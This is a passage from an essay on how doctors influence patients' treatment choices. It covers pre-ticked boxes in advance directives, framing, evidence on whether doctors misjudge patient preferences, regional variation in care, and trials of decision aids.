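Naser-Tavakolian and colleagues advise doctors to give numbers so that patients can judge the risks for themselves. This would help, because a man who hears "30 in 100" can decide whether that is a lot, but the doctor's choice of numbers still matters.

### Boxes already ticked

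In an advance directive, a person records what treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. For *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 seriously ill patients. Some forms had a box already ticked for care aimed at comfort, others for care aimed at prolonging life, and the rest had no box ticked. Patients could change the answer by ticking another box.

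| Box already ticked | Chose comfort |
|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% |
| None | 61% |
| Longer life | 43% |

The pre-ticked box moved the result by 34 percentage points, even though the decision was very personal. Some patients may have taken the tick as advice from the hospital, while others may have had no firm preference or too little energy to think about it.

Telling people about the default does not remove its effect. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues told people about the pre-ticked boxes in an imaginary directive, either before they filled it in or afterwards with a chance to change their answers, and the defaults still influenced them. Defenders of nudges can take this as a sign that people don't mind the influence, but it could equally mean that people who know about it still can't tell what they would have chosen without it.

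Halpern and colleagues published a larger trial in 2020. The defaults again changed what patients chose, but did not change how many days they spent out of hospital or how long they lived.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

The form without a tick isn't neutral, because the hospital will usually try to keep a patient alive if he leaves it blank. So 61% isn't necessarily the true share of patients who wanted comfort. A doctor also has to describe one treatment first, and to choose between saying that 90 out of 100 patients survive and saying that 10 die. Even asking about a patient's values can influence him. A man may start to worry about sex because his urologist asked about it before she asked about sleep.

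Perfect neutrality is therefore probably impossible, but some presentations are much more one-sided than others. A doctor who gives the absolute risk of both strokes and bleeds influences her patient less than one who uses whichever figures suit her case. Some writers conclude from the lack of perfect neutrality that an expert may as well steer people towards what is good for them, but this doesn't follow, because the expert can still choose to influence them less.

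A more practical test is whether the patient would make the same choice if the doctor had presented it the other way round. She can often find out by giving both figures, as in "Out of 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive it and 10 die," which takes only a few seconds longer than giving one. If the patient wants surgery when he thinks about the 90 and radiation when he thinks about the 10, he doesn't have a settled preference yet and needs more time. If he wants surgery either way, the wording has done no harm.

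A hospital could also vary the order in which it lists treatments, so that each one comes first for half of its patients. This would cancel out the bias in the hospital's overall figures, but it would not help an individual patient who picked the first treatment on his list.

### Giving advice that a patient can question

The easiest improvement is for doctors to ask what matters to the patient before giving their own opinion. Researchers quoted by American Medical News (2011) gave family doctors this advice and added that doctors should explain how they reached their recommendation. Pieterse and colleagues also think a recommendation fits well into a shared decision if it doesn't come too early and takes account of what the patient has said.

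A urologist might say, "You told me that you sleep badly but that your sex life matters more to you, so I would wait. If sleep mattered more, I would suggest the operation." The patient can then correct her if she has misunderstood him. He can also see which part of her advice rests on medical knowledge and what would have to change for her to recommend something else. This is much more useful to him than hearing that surgery is the standard treatment.

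It also helps if the patient commits himself a little before he hears the doctor's opinion, perhaps by saying which way he is leaning and why. Writing down reasons seems to protect people from framing as well. *Framing Effect Debiasing in Medical Decision Making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment no longer chose differently depending on the wording.

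These habits take time, and a doctor can ask the questions without letting the answers affect her advice. *‘So Let's Go On Like This?’* describes consultations in which clinicians asked people with multiple sclerosis about their lives and priorities, then moved quickly to a recommendation without discussing how it related to those priorities, and the patients mostly just agreed.

### Finding out which influence is legitimate

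A good recommendation depends on what the patient wants. Hospitals could test whether urologists' recommendations meet that standard. After each man was diagnosed with early prostate cancer, but before he saw a urologist, an interviewer would record what he cared about. The urologist would see the answers for a random half of the men. If her advice to those men varied with their priorities, and their treatments matched those priorities more closely than in the other half, her influence would be helping them get what they valued. If her advice stayed the same whatever they wanted, as it apparently did for the veterans, the men would be following her priorities or those in the guideline.

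A second trial could test whether patients follow advice for its reasons. Every man would hear a recommendation, and a randomly chosen half would also hear which facts and which assumptions about their priorities it depended on. The explanation should make men who don't share the assumed priorities less likely to follow the advice, and should have little effect on men who do. If it made no difference to either group, the men would be following the advice mainly because it came from a doctor.

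The results would matter most to people who want doctors to defer because they think deferring leads to better choices. People who think the decision belongs to the patient would also ask whether a doctor wrongs him by steering him, without his noticing, to the treatment he would have chosen anyway, and no trial could answer that.

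## Do experts know what their clients want?

A doctor can fit her advice to a patient's values only if she knows what those values are. Most doctors think they are already good at judging this, according to Mulley and colleagues, who believe doctors are often wrong.

### Why nobody notices the mistake

Linda, who had breast surgery although she did not have cancer, learned of the error because a pathologist found no tumour in the tissue. Susan did have a tumour, which the mastectomy removed, so her pathology results did not show that she would have preferred hormone therapy. Without her friend's example, she would have felt anxious and sad after the operation without knowing that anyone had made a mistake.

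Mulley and colleagues argue that doctors rarely suffer for misjudging what their patients want, whereas a company that misjudges its customers may go bankrupt.

Since patients like Susan don't complain, it is also hard to find out how common such mistakes are. Mulley and colleagues therefore rely on indirect evidence. Doctors and patients list different priorities, patients choose differently once they know more, and treatment rates vary between regions.

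### One woman in fifteen

According to *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, doctors think keeping the breast is a top priority for 71% of women with breast cancer, but the actual figure is 7%. These often-quoted figures come from Lee and colleagues' *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010). The researchers used surveys to decide which facts and goals to include in questionnaires about three treatment decisions. An average of 17 patients and 21 providers answered each survey.

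Lee, Levin and Sepucha (2008) give more detail in *Decision making about breast cancer treatment*, an earlier account of what appear to be the same surveys. Fifteen breast cancer survivors and 14 providers answered the questions about surgery. Both groups rated how important each of eight goals was to patients' decisions, then picked the three most important.

The 71% seems to be the share of providers who put keeping the breast in their own top three, since 10 out of 14 is 71%. It is not their estimate of how many patients cared about it. Likewise, the 7% is one woman out of 15. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but one more woman would have almost doubled the patients' figure.

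The comparison could mislead even if thousands of people had answered. Suppose half of all women care a lot about keeping their breast. Every doctor could reasonably list it among the three most important goals, and the survey would then show 100% of doctors choosing it but only 50% of patients. Yet each doctor might know which of her own patients cared about it.

Two other figures from this research have similar problems. Mulley and colleagues write that doctors believe 96% of patients considering chemotherapy make living as long as possible a top priority, when 59% do. Those percentages fit 26 of 27 providers and 10 of 17 patients. Mulley and colleagues also write that no doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis was important to women considering breast reconstruction. In the 2008 account, however, 28% of providers rated it very or extremely important, though presumably none put it in their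 top three. Patients did care about it more, and 77% gave it one of those ratings.

A larger survey by some of the same researchers casts further doubt on the 7%. *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012) reports replies from 440 women treated for early breast cancer, at least 30% of whom put keeping the breast among their top three goals.

### Matching operations to goals

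The 2012 survey also found that 89% of women had the operation that matched their goals. This figure is a concordance score, which measures how often people's treatment fits what they say matters to them.

To calculate concordance, Sepucha and colleagues asked each woman to rate several goals from 0 to 10, such as keeping her breast, removing it for peace of mind and avoiding radiation. They then fitted a statistical model that used her ratings and the stage of her cancer to estimate the probability that she had chosen mastectomy. Each extra point for peace of mind multiplied the odds of mastectomy by 1.88, so a woman who gave it 9 had about 23 times the odds of an otherwise identical woman who gave it 4. A woman's treatment counted as concordant if she had a mastectomy and the model put her probability at 50% or more, or if she kept her breast and the model put it below 50%.

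Of the 383 women in this analysis, 272 (71%) had kept their breast, so someone who knew nothing about their goals could have been right that often by always guessing "kept her breast". The score of 89% is a real improvement on that, but a smaller one than it first appears.

The researchers also fitted the model to the operations the women received, so it shows what usually happened to women with particular goals, not what should have happened. If surgeons had talked most women who feared radiation into an operation that required it, the model would have predicted that operation for such women and classified them as well matched.

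The women answered about two and a half years after their diagnosis, and some may have adjusted their goals by then to fit the operation they had. But hindsight is probably not the whole explanation. *Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011) describes 125 women who used a decision aid before choosing. Those who chose mastectomy differed clearly from the others on the same three goals, and 98% of the women knew that survival was the same with either operation.

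Only 57% of the women in the 2012 survey knew that. A woman who wrongly thought a mastectomy would help her live longer might have wanted one for peace of mind, and she would be scored as well matched. But a preference diagnosis is supposed to identify what she would choose if fully informed. UT Austin's *Study poor decision support for breast cancer patients* (2017) reports results by a stricter standard, under which a choice must be both informed and in line with the patient's goals. More than half of women having a mastectomy made decisions about breast reconstruction that didn't meet it.

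Concordance scores can be high even when goals seem to play no part. In a second paper, *Measuring decision quality*, Lee, Wetschler and colleagues (2014) applied a similar method to chemotherapy. None of the patients' goals meaningfully predicted who had chemotherapy, but the score was still 77.6%, because the model also used each woman's age and whether her tumour responded to hormones. Fewer than half of the patients (42.9%) said a doctor had asked whether they wanted chemotherapy. Doctors may have ignored what these women wanted, but the questionnaire may also have failed to detect it. Nearly everyone gave the highest rating to avoiding a recurrence, so that goal could hardly explain why some women had chemotherapy and others didn't.

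It is also unclear whether a mismatch on these scores makes patients unhappy. In the 2012 survey, 91% of well-matched women said they would have the same surgery again, compared with 85% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The scores may be missing something, or patients may come to accept whichever surgery they had, as Susan tried to.

Researchers can also ask patients what they want and what they think they are getting. AJMC's *Many patients with advanced cancer report care misaligned with their goals* describes research in which about a quarter of patients with advanced cancer preferred life-extending care, but 51% thought their treatment was meant to extend their lives. So at least a quarter thought they were getting life-extending treatment but had not said they preferred it. Some may have misunderstood what their treatment was for, as many chemotherapy patients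 do.

### Choices that changed with better information

Mulley and colleagues think the clearest sign of misdiagnosis is that patients choose differently after learning more. The table shows the figures they give for four conditions, along with a randomised chemotherapy trial described in *Importance of decision quality in breast cancer care* (Sepucha and Belkora, 2010).

| Decision | Less informed | Better informed |
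|---|---|---|
| Surgery for heavy menstrual bleeding | 48% | 38% |
| Surgery or a stent for stable angina | 75% | 58% |
| Back surgery for a herniated disc | 47% | 32% |
| Back surgery for spinal stenosis | 29% | 39% |
| Chemotherapy for early breast cancer | 87% | 57% |

The back pain results are especially convincing. A herniated disc usually gets better without surgery, while spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, usually doesn't. Better-informed patients wanted less surgery for herniated discs and more for stenosis, so the information was not simply putting people off operations. In a study with equal numbers of both kinds of patient, surgery would have fallen only from 38% to 35.5%, and the information would have seemed to make little difference.

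Each figure in the table could hide changes of this kind. When the rate of surgery for menstrual bleeding falls from 48% to 38%, perhaps 10 women in 100 have decided against it, or perhaps 20 have decided against it and 10 others in favour. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the gap between the two percentages is therefore the smallest share of patients whose choice could have changed.

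The evidence on enlarged prostates is weaker. In an observational study from 1995, 40% fewer men preferred surgery once they knew it could cause sexual problems. A later randomised trial found the same reduction but was too small to rule out chance. A British trial, also too small to be conclusive, found that more men chose surgery after being informed. Mulley and colleagues mention both trials in a footnote to their full report, but their summary for doctors gives only the 40% figure.

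The researchers had a stake in such results. Mulley received consulting fees for designing decision aids and royalties from a company that distributed them. Elwyn had founded a group that produced free one-page comparisons of treatments, and he advised a company that sold decision support. Sepucha received salary and research support from a foundation that helped produce decision aids. These interests, which the researchers declared, are a reason to check which results get into the summary, though they don't make the trial results wrong.

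These studies also measure what patients didn't know more directly than what doctors misjudged. A cardiologist may correctly see that her patient wants to avoid a heart attack, while he asks for a stent because he wrongly thinks it will prevent one. By Mulley and colleagues' definition, she has misdiagnosed his preference if she takes his request at face value. But she needs to correct his mistake more than she needs to ask again what he values.

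Leaving out preferences altogether can be very misleading. In a Canadian study by Hawker and colleagues (2001), expert doctors identified candidates for joint replacement from medical information alone. After a standard conversation about the options and their outcomes, only 8–15% of these patients wanted the operation. The doctors had left out preferences on purpose and the patients could still refuse, so this doesn't mean the doctors were wrong about the rest. But a hospital that planned its operations from medical need alone would expect far too many patients.

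### What doctors choose for themselves

Mulley and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Ubel and colleagues as a sign that doctors struggle to see treatment from a patient's point of view until they fall ill themselves. The study included the experiment on a dangerous flu, in which doctors chose the option with the higher death rate more often for themselves than for a patient.

The doctors in that experiment only imagined having flu, so it can't show what they would learn from being ill. The researchers also didn't ask any patients what they wanted. If doctors' choices for themselves are a good guide to what well-informed patients want, as Mulley and colleagues suggest, then the doctors' advice was too cautious about death. But they may have advised cautiously because they didn't want to risk someone else's life, and some patients would be grateful for that.

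The experiment is evidence against the idea that doctors misjudge patients simply by assuming that everyone wants what they want. The Canadian financial advisers seem to have made roughly that assumption, but these doctors recommended something different from what they would have chosen for themselves. They could still have been wrong about what the patient wanted.

### How common the mistake is

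No study has measured how often doctors misdiagnose their patients' preferences. Mulley and colleagues call such mistakes commonplace, but their main recommendation is that the health service start counting them.

In the studies of better-informed patients, between 10 and 30 in every 100 chose differently, not counting changes that cancelled out. As a rough guess, then, probably at least one in ten patients facing decisions like these would turn down a treatment they are due to get, or want one they are not, if they knew more. That is enough to call the problem common. The true figure could be much higher, but the 71% and 7% are poor evidence for that.

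Applying this guess to medicine as a whole would be a mistake. Researchers chose these conditions partly because they expected patients' values to matter, and few people with broken hips would have changed their minds. Some of the studies also recorded the treatment patients said they preferred rather than the one they received.

In a direct test, a surgeon would finish an ordinary consultation about early breast cancer and then privately write down which operation she planned, which one she thought the woman would choose if fully informed, and how sure she was. Someone with no stake in either operation would then explain the options to the woman, correct any misunderstandings and ask her to choose a week later. The surgeon would see the answer before operating. The share of wrong guesses would be the rate at which surgeons misdiagnose women's preferences, and comparing the planned operations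 with the women's choices would show how many had been about to have the wrong one.

Researchers would have to compare the surgeons with someone who always guessed the more popular operation. They would also need to ask some women twice which operation they wanted, because if one woman in ten changed her mind within a week, even an excellent surgeon would appear to be wrong about some of them. They should also check how often the surgeons who felt sure were wrong. If they were wrong nearly as often as those who had doubts, a surgeon could not use her own doubts to decide when to ask more questions.

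## Regional differences in treatment: whose values do they reflect?

Mulley and colleagues, who think doctors often misjudge what patients want, point out that similar patients get very different treatment depending on where they live. The epidemiologist John Wennberg noticed this in the 1960s. In one Vermont town, about 70% of children had had their tonsils removed by adolescence, compared with about 20% in a nearby town. According to a New York Times article excerpted by Dartmouth (2014), the children in both towns were equally healthy before and after the operations. When Wennberg showed the doctors in the first town his figures, they changed their practice.

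Wennberg and Gittelsohn's *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973) described wide differences in care between neighbouring Vermont communities. A town could have a high rate of one operation and a low rate of another, so its residents can't simply have been sicker overall. The Dartmouth Atlas, which Wennberg later led, extended this work to the whole United States. The Atlas uses insurance claims to compare how often patients in 306 hospital regions have various procedures, according to Managed Care's *9 Ways To Reduce Unwarranted Variation*.

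Large differences persist, especially near the end of life. *Regional Variation in Use of End-of-Life Care at Hospitals, Intensive Care Units* found that hospital, intensive care and hospice use by dying Americans varied more than threefold between regions from 2010 to 2016. *Regional variation in hospital care at the end-of-life of Dutch patients* found at least a twofold regional difference among people with lung cancer in the Netherlands, so American insurance can't be the whole explanation.

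*Regional variation in care at the end of life* quotes the Dartmouth Atlas's conclusion that care for dying patients depends on "where the patient happens to live" and not on what the patient prefers. That conclusion does not show that doctors in each place are following their own values.

### How many children had the wrong treatment

Some simple arithmetic shows why the tonsil figures are worrying. Take 100 children from each town, and suppose that *p* families out of 100 would have chosen the operation if fully informed. The first town operated on 70 children and the second on 20, so the number of children who got the wrong treatment is at least:

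|70 − *p*| + |20 − *p*|

If 40 families in each town would have chosen surgery, at least 30 children in the first town had an operation their families would have refused, and at least 20 in the second missed one their families would have wanted. That makes at least 50 mistakes, and no value of *p* gives fewer. So at least a quarter of the 200 children had the wrong treatment, and we can work this out without knowing what any family wanted.

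The argument assumes that *p* is the same in both towns. That is plausible for two neighbouring towns with equally healthy children, but less so for Miami and Minneapolis, where patients may differ in how ill they are or in what they want. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why doctors in the two towns behaved so differently.

### Possible reasons for the differences

One reason might be the supply of hospital beds, since a doctor can more easily admit a doubtful case when a bed is free. Admission rates for broken hips are similar across the United States and unrelated to the number of beds, according to The Incidental Economist's *Supply sensitive care*. But bed capacity is associated with more than half of the regional variation in admissions for conditions that don't need surgery. Money could matter too, because many doctors earn more when they provide more treatment. Skill is a better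 reason for treatment rates to differ, since a surgeon who gets unusually good results should probably operate more often.

Wennberg himself mostly blamed uncertainty. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Modus Operandi* (1984) reports his view that treatment varies most where doctors disagree about how best to diagnose and treat a condition. Even among doctors' families, paediatricians' children had tonsillectomies at a different rate from other doctors' children, and a passage quoted in Dartmouth Medicine attributes this to differences of opinion about the operation's value. These parents had no financial reason to choose surgery and knew their children well, so they probably just disagreed about whether it helped.

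### Patients who move

In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016), Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams separated the effects of patients from those of places by following people who moved. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans over 65. In 2010 Medicare spent an average of $14,423 per enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjusting for age, sex and race.

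Suppose a woman moves from Miami to Minneapolis. If Miami spends more because of its doctors and hospitals, the amount of care she uses should quickly fall to the Minneapolis level. If it spends more because its residents are sicker or want more treatment, she should keep using as much care as before. Her use will probably end up somewhere in between, and the size of the drop shows how much of the difference is due to place.

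The researchers adjusted for local prices and described each person's yearly care with an equation, which in simplified form is:

log(care) = patient effect + place effect + effects of age, year and time since moving

The logarithm turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. The patient effect covers everything lasting about a person, including unrecorded wishes and illnesses, and stays the same when the person moves.

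Moving can coincide with an increase in care, for instance when people move because they are ill, so the researchers compared moves in opposite directions. Suppose care changes by −0.2 on the log scale for people who move from a high-use region to a low-use one, and by +0.4 for people who move the other way. The difference due to place is then half of 0.4 − (−0.2), or 0.3, and moving itself adds 0.1. If average care differs by 0.6 between residents of the two regions, place accounts for half of the gap and differences between patients account for the other half.

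The study included about 500,000 movers and 2 million people who stayed put. Movers' use of care jumped about halfway towards the average in their new region, then stayed there for up to nine years. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that patients accounted for 47% (margin of error about 41% to 52%) of the gap between regions with above-median and below-median use. Comparing more extreme groups of regions gave 39–44%. Comparing only Miami and Minneapolis gave a less precise estimate of 30%.

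The patients' share was 71% for emergency room visits but 9% for diagnostic tests. This makes sense, since patients usually decide whether to go to an emergency room, while doctors order the tests.

The method would exaggerate the effect of place if people whose health suddenly got worse tended to move to high-use regions. But those people should need less care as they recovered, and the researchers saw no such decline. They can't rule out that patients learned in middle age to expect whatever their local doctors did, in which case part of the patients' share would have come from doctors. The patients' share fell to about a quarter when the researchers measured care in dollars instead of logarithms, perhaps because patients have less influence over the most expensive care.

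### How much of the patients' share is preference

The 47% attributed to patients includes both illness and preference, and only preference is relevant to whether doctors defer. The two are hard to separate because doctors who order more tests find more disease, so medical records overstate how sick patients in high-use regions are. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated, again from patients who moved, that about half of the regional variation in recorded illness came from these differences in diagnosis. After correcting for them, they could attribute 22–37% of the gap in care to illness, down from 40–80%.

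Subtracting 22–37% from 47% leaves 10–25% of the gap to be explained by patients' preferences and unrecorded illness. Even this may overstate how far care follows patients' values, since some patients want a treatment only because they misunderstand what it does, such as those who expect a stent to prevent heart attacks.

Baker, Bundorf and Kessler (2014) measured preferences more directly in *Patients' preferences explain a small but significant share of regional variation*, by surveying people about the care they would want in their last six months. Preferences explained 5% of the regional variation in total Medicare spending, health and income explained 12%, and supply factors such as the number of specialists and hospital beds explained 23%. Preferences mattered most for spending on end-of-life care, which was the subject of the survey.

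### Cowboys and comforters

Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, surveyed doctors as well as patients. They described to the doctors two imaginary patients, aged 75 and 85, whose heart failure caused symptoms even at rest. Both were already taking the best available drugs, and up to half of such patients die within a year. Cardiologists rated how often they would recommend each of several treatments for both patients, and primary care doctors did so for only the older one.

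The researchers called doctors "cowboys" if, for every patient they were asked about, they would recommend at least one intensive treatment most of the time, such as a pacemaker or admission to intensive care. Professional guidelines advised against such treatment for these patients. "Comforters" were doctors who would usually discuss palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms. About 24% of the doctors were cowboys and 37% were comforters, including a few who were both.

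The study compared 985 doctors' answers with Medicare spending on the last two years of life in 74 regions. The shares of cowboys and comforters explained 36% of the variation in spending between regions. Adding how often doctors asked patients with stable conditions to come back raised this to 62%. Patients' preferences, from a survey of 1,516 people, explained 20% alone, but adding them to the doctors' answers only raised the total from 62% to 66%.

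These results are striking for a sample of about 13 doctors per region. But the comparison is slightly unfair to patients, because 20 people represent a region's patients less well than 13 doctors represent its doctors. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that they probably measured patients' preferences less accurately.

They also estimated what would happen if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all doctors followed the guidelines on return visits. Medicare spending in these regions would fall by 35% at the end of life, by 12% after a heart attack and by up to 12% overall. They call this calculation conjectural, and it assumes that the doctors' attitudes cause the differences in spending.

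Cutler and colleagues attribute most of the differences between doctors to beliefs about what works, but they did not measure those beliefs directly. They found that how doctors were paid, where they worked and whether they feared lawsuits explained little. Doctors who worked alone or with one partner were more likely to be cowboys, but only 9% of all doctors admitted that financial incentives had sometimes led them to intervene. Cutler and colleagues called the unexplained differences "beliefs", but these could also include values, such as a doctor's conviction that one more month of life is worth almost any suffering.

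Doctors count as comforters if they raise the subject of palliative care, whether or not they prefer it themselves. Most patients with a poor prognosis do not want life-sustaining treatment at the very end, according to *End-of-life cohorts from the Dartmouth Institute*. Regions with many comforters may therefore spend less partly because their patients hear about an option they like.

### Doctors who move

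David Molitor found in a 2018 study that cardiologists who moved to another region largely adapted to local practice. Their personal styles explained only a small share of the differences between regions. If their treatment decisions had come from their own values, they would presumably have kept making the same ones after moving.

Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) studied all kinds of doctors in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* and found a larger role for the individual doctor. When a doctor moved, the amount of care her average patient received changed by only about 40% of the difference between her old and new regions. Doctors explained at least a third of the regional differences and patients about half. The practice environment, including hospitals, equipment and local norms, explained less than 15%.

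Cardiologists were an exception in this study too, perhaps because their work depends on facilities such as a catheterisation laboratory. About two-fifths of the doctors' share reflected the mix of specialists in a region rather than differences in how doctors in the same specialty practised.

Patients influenced their care mainly through how many doctors they saw in a year, and much less through how much each doctor did. This fits the earlier results for emergency rooms and diagnostic tests. Patients who decide for themselves whether to see a doctor may have little say in what happens during the visit.

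### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Explained by patients | Explained by doctors and places |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein and colleagues | 47% (illness and preferences) | 53% |
| Badinski and colleagues | about half (illness and preferences) | at least a third doctors, under 15% practice environment |
| Baker and colleagues | 5% preferences, 12% health and income | 23% supply |
| Cutler and colleagues, end of life | 20% preferences alone | 62% doctors' answers alone |

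These figures conflict less than they seem to. The first two studies count everything patients take with them when they move, while the other two count only what a survey or medical record picked up, so their figures for patients are lower. The two percentages in the last row also overlap, because patients who want aggressive care may live near doctors who provide it. Patients plausibly account for roughly half of the differences in overall care, with preferences making up the smaller part of that half.

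### More care without longer lives

*Re-Examining Geographic Variation in Health and Health Care* (January 2026), by Finkelstein and Gentzkow, who both worked on the original study of movers, keeps the estimate that place explains 50–60% of the differences in spending. It adds a comparison with earlier work on how long people live after moving to different regions. Regions that cause Medicare to spend more on a given person do not make that person live longer.

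Researchers had long known that people in high-spending regions are no healthier, but those people might have been sicker to begin with. The new comparison largely rules this out. Finkelstein and Gentzkow say that either the extra care does little good or some regions are so badly run that they spend more and achieve less. In a badly run region, extra treatment could still help patients, and cutting it might harm them.

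Patients value things other than a longer life, such as relief from their symptoms, so this result doesn't show that patients in high-spending regions would have refused the extra care.

### Mistaken beliefs and imposed values

A cardiologist might recommend a defibrillator for a dying man because he wrongly thinks it will help. This is a factual mistake, like the one the Canadian financial advisers made when they bought expensive funds for themselves as well as their clients. Another cardiologist might recommend it because he thinks a few extra weeks are worth the risk of a painful death, in which case he has put his own values in place of the patient's.

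Asking the patient what he wants would restrain the second doctor but might not help with the first. A doctor who overestimates a treatment's benefits will pass on the error when he explains the options, and the patient may then choose a treatment that is wrong by his own values. Neither informed consent nor shared decision-making protects the patient from this error.

Most of the evidence suggests that regional differences reflect beliefs and local custom more than deeply held values. The Vermont doctors changed their practice when they saw how it compared with their neighbours', and cardiologists who move adapt to the practice in their new region. People don't usually give up their values so easily. But whatever the cause, doctors whose habits vary this much can't all be checking carefully what each patient wants.

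### What treatment rates can't show

Treatment rates could differ between regions even if every doctor deferred perfectly to patients, because patients in one region might be sicker or want different things. Equal rates would not prove that doctors defer, either. Suppose that 50 of every 100 men in each of two towns would choose prostate surgery, and surgeons in both towns operate on 50 of every 100. The surgeons may have operated on exactly the men who wanted it, or only on men who would have preferred to wait.

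To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what each patient wanted. In *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed 5,373 older Americans who had said whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were dying in severe pain, or if they were dying and unable to speak, walk or recognise others. Their answers had no clear relationship with how often they went into hospital or intensive care, whether they received life-prolonging treatment, or what their care cost. But among those who died, people who would accept treatment in both situations had 1.8 times the odds of dying in hospital.

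This could mean doctors ignored what their patients wanted, but there are other explanations. People gave their answers years before many of them fell seriously ill, and may have changed their minds. Few needed life-prolonging treatment at all, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A trial could better separate the explanations. Researchers could choose regions with high and low rates of stents for stable angina, explain the options to each patient and record which he would choose. They would then randomly assign cardiologists to receive a summary of the evidence on stents, their patient's choice, both or neither. If the summary narrowed the gap between the regions' rates, mistaken beliefs were probably causing it. If learning the patient's choice narrowed the gap, cardiologists had been misreading or neglecting what patients wanted. If a cardiologist knew both the evidence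 and his patient's choice but still pressed for a different treatment, it would be much harder to deny that he was imposing his own values.

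## Can decision aids and training give patients a real say?

Doctors are poor judges of how much they involve their patients. Most American doctors who prefer to share decisions think they already do, and patients can feel they chose freely even when a doctor steered them. So to find out whether training or better information gives patients more say, researchers record consultations and score what the doctor does.

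### Scoring a consultation

OPTION (Observing Patient Involvement in Decision Making) is a common scale for measuring how much doctors involve patients in decisions. *Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making* (Noordman, Noordam and colleagues, 2024) describes its shorter version, which has five items. An observer rates the doctor's effort from 0 (none) to 4 (exemplary) on each item: pointing out that there is a choice to make, offering to help the patient think it through, explaining the options, asking what the patient prefers, and taking the answer into account. The observer then converts the total to a score out of 100. A doctor who makes a slight effort on three items and none on the other two gets 3 points out of 20, or a score of 15.

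General practitioners typically score about that. Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, reviewed 29 studies published between 2003 and 2022. Where the doctors had no special training, the median score was 16, and only one of 21 studies reported a score above 30. Scores did not rise over the two decades, averaging 21.7 in studies published before 2012 and 18.7 in those from 2013 onwards.

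A low score doesn't always mean a consultation was bad. Some visits to a GP involve no real choice, and a doctor who has known her patient for 20 years may not need to ask what he cares about. Observers also disagree. Two who scored the same recordings for Noordman and colleagues initially agreed only 44% of the time. But this disagreement probably doesn't explain the low scores, which appeared in nearly every study, whoever did the scoring.

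Training and decision aids help somewhat. Ubbink and colleagues combined seven studies and found an average gain of 11.7 points (margin of error 7.5 to 16.0), though results varied widely. That gain is about one step better on two or three of the scale's five items. One study compared telephone calls with face-to-face visits, which is neither training nor an aid, but leaving it out along with another weak study made little difference. Nobody checked how long the gains lasted. Doctors who had some training before a study began did not score significantly higher than the rest.

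Decision aids that doctors use during consultations may most help the patients they would otherwise involve least. In *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients*, Keij, Branda and colleagues (2024) pooled ten American studies with 1,614 patients, about half of them from a single trial. Doctors' scores for involving patients averaged 29.0 in ordinary consultations and 36.7 with an aid. In ordinary consultations, they scored 21.0 with the least educated patients and 27.5 with the most educated. With an aid, the scores were 38.7 and 40.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps doctors stop guessing who wants to take part when they have the same cards or charts to go through with everyone.

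### What decision aids achieve in trials

A decision aid states the decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters to them. The NHS leaflet on enlarged prostates does this with a table of outcomes and a page of scales for the patient to mark. Keij and colleagues describe a simpler kind of aid, a set of cards that each compare the treatments in one respect. A patient choosing a diabetes drug can start with the card on whatever concerns her most, such as having to inject herself.

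Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, first published a review of these aids in 2003. The latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 people and 71 different decisions. *Utiliser des outils d’aide à la décision pour les patients* (Henrard, 2024), an appraisal for Belgian doctors, gives the results for each group, which appear here beside the review's pooled estimates.

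| | Usual care | Decision aid | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score out of 100 | 58.6 | 70.3 | 11.9 points higher |
| Judged the risks accurately | 28.1% | 53.2% | 1.94 times as likely |
| Made an informed choice that matched their values | 29.5% | 48.1% | 1.75 times as likely |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 25.7% | 18.8% | 0.72 times as likely |
| Average regret score out of 100 | 15.6 | 14.5 | no clear difference |

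The pooled effects don't exactly match the first two columns, presumably because the reviewers weighted the trials when they combined them.

These are large improvements for something as cheap as a leaflet or a video. But even with an aid, about half the people didn't make an informed choice that matched their values, and nearly half misjudged the risks.

The finding that decision aids help patients make choices that match their values matters most for deference, but it is also the least certain. Only 21 of the 209 trials reported this outcome, and Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates confidence in the result as only moderate for this reason. Trials that measured it and found no effect may have gone unpublished. A choice also has to be informed to count as a match, so some of the improvement may come from patients knowing more rather than from doctors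 or patients paying more attention to what the patient values.

The similar regret scores are a poor measure of whether people chose well, because someone who never hears of a better option has no reason to regret missing it. They do suggest that taking part doesn't leave patients with the self-blame that some of the sick people Schneider quotes had feared.

Doctors often worry that decision aids will take too long. Consultations were no longer than usual when patients used an aid beforehand, and 1.5 minutes longer on average when doctor and patient used one together. That is not much for a decision about surgery, but a GP who used an aid this way with ten patients a day would need another 15 minutes.

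### Whether informed patients choose less surgery

In 2011, Cochrane reviewers estimated that decision aids reduced the number of people choosing major elective surgery by 20%. This made aids attractive to anyone paying for operations. The 2014 edition of the review gave almost the same figure, but the estimate shrank in the 2017 edition (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues). A separate analysis of 58 trials, *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023), found practically no effect.

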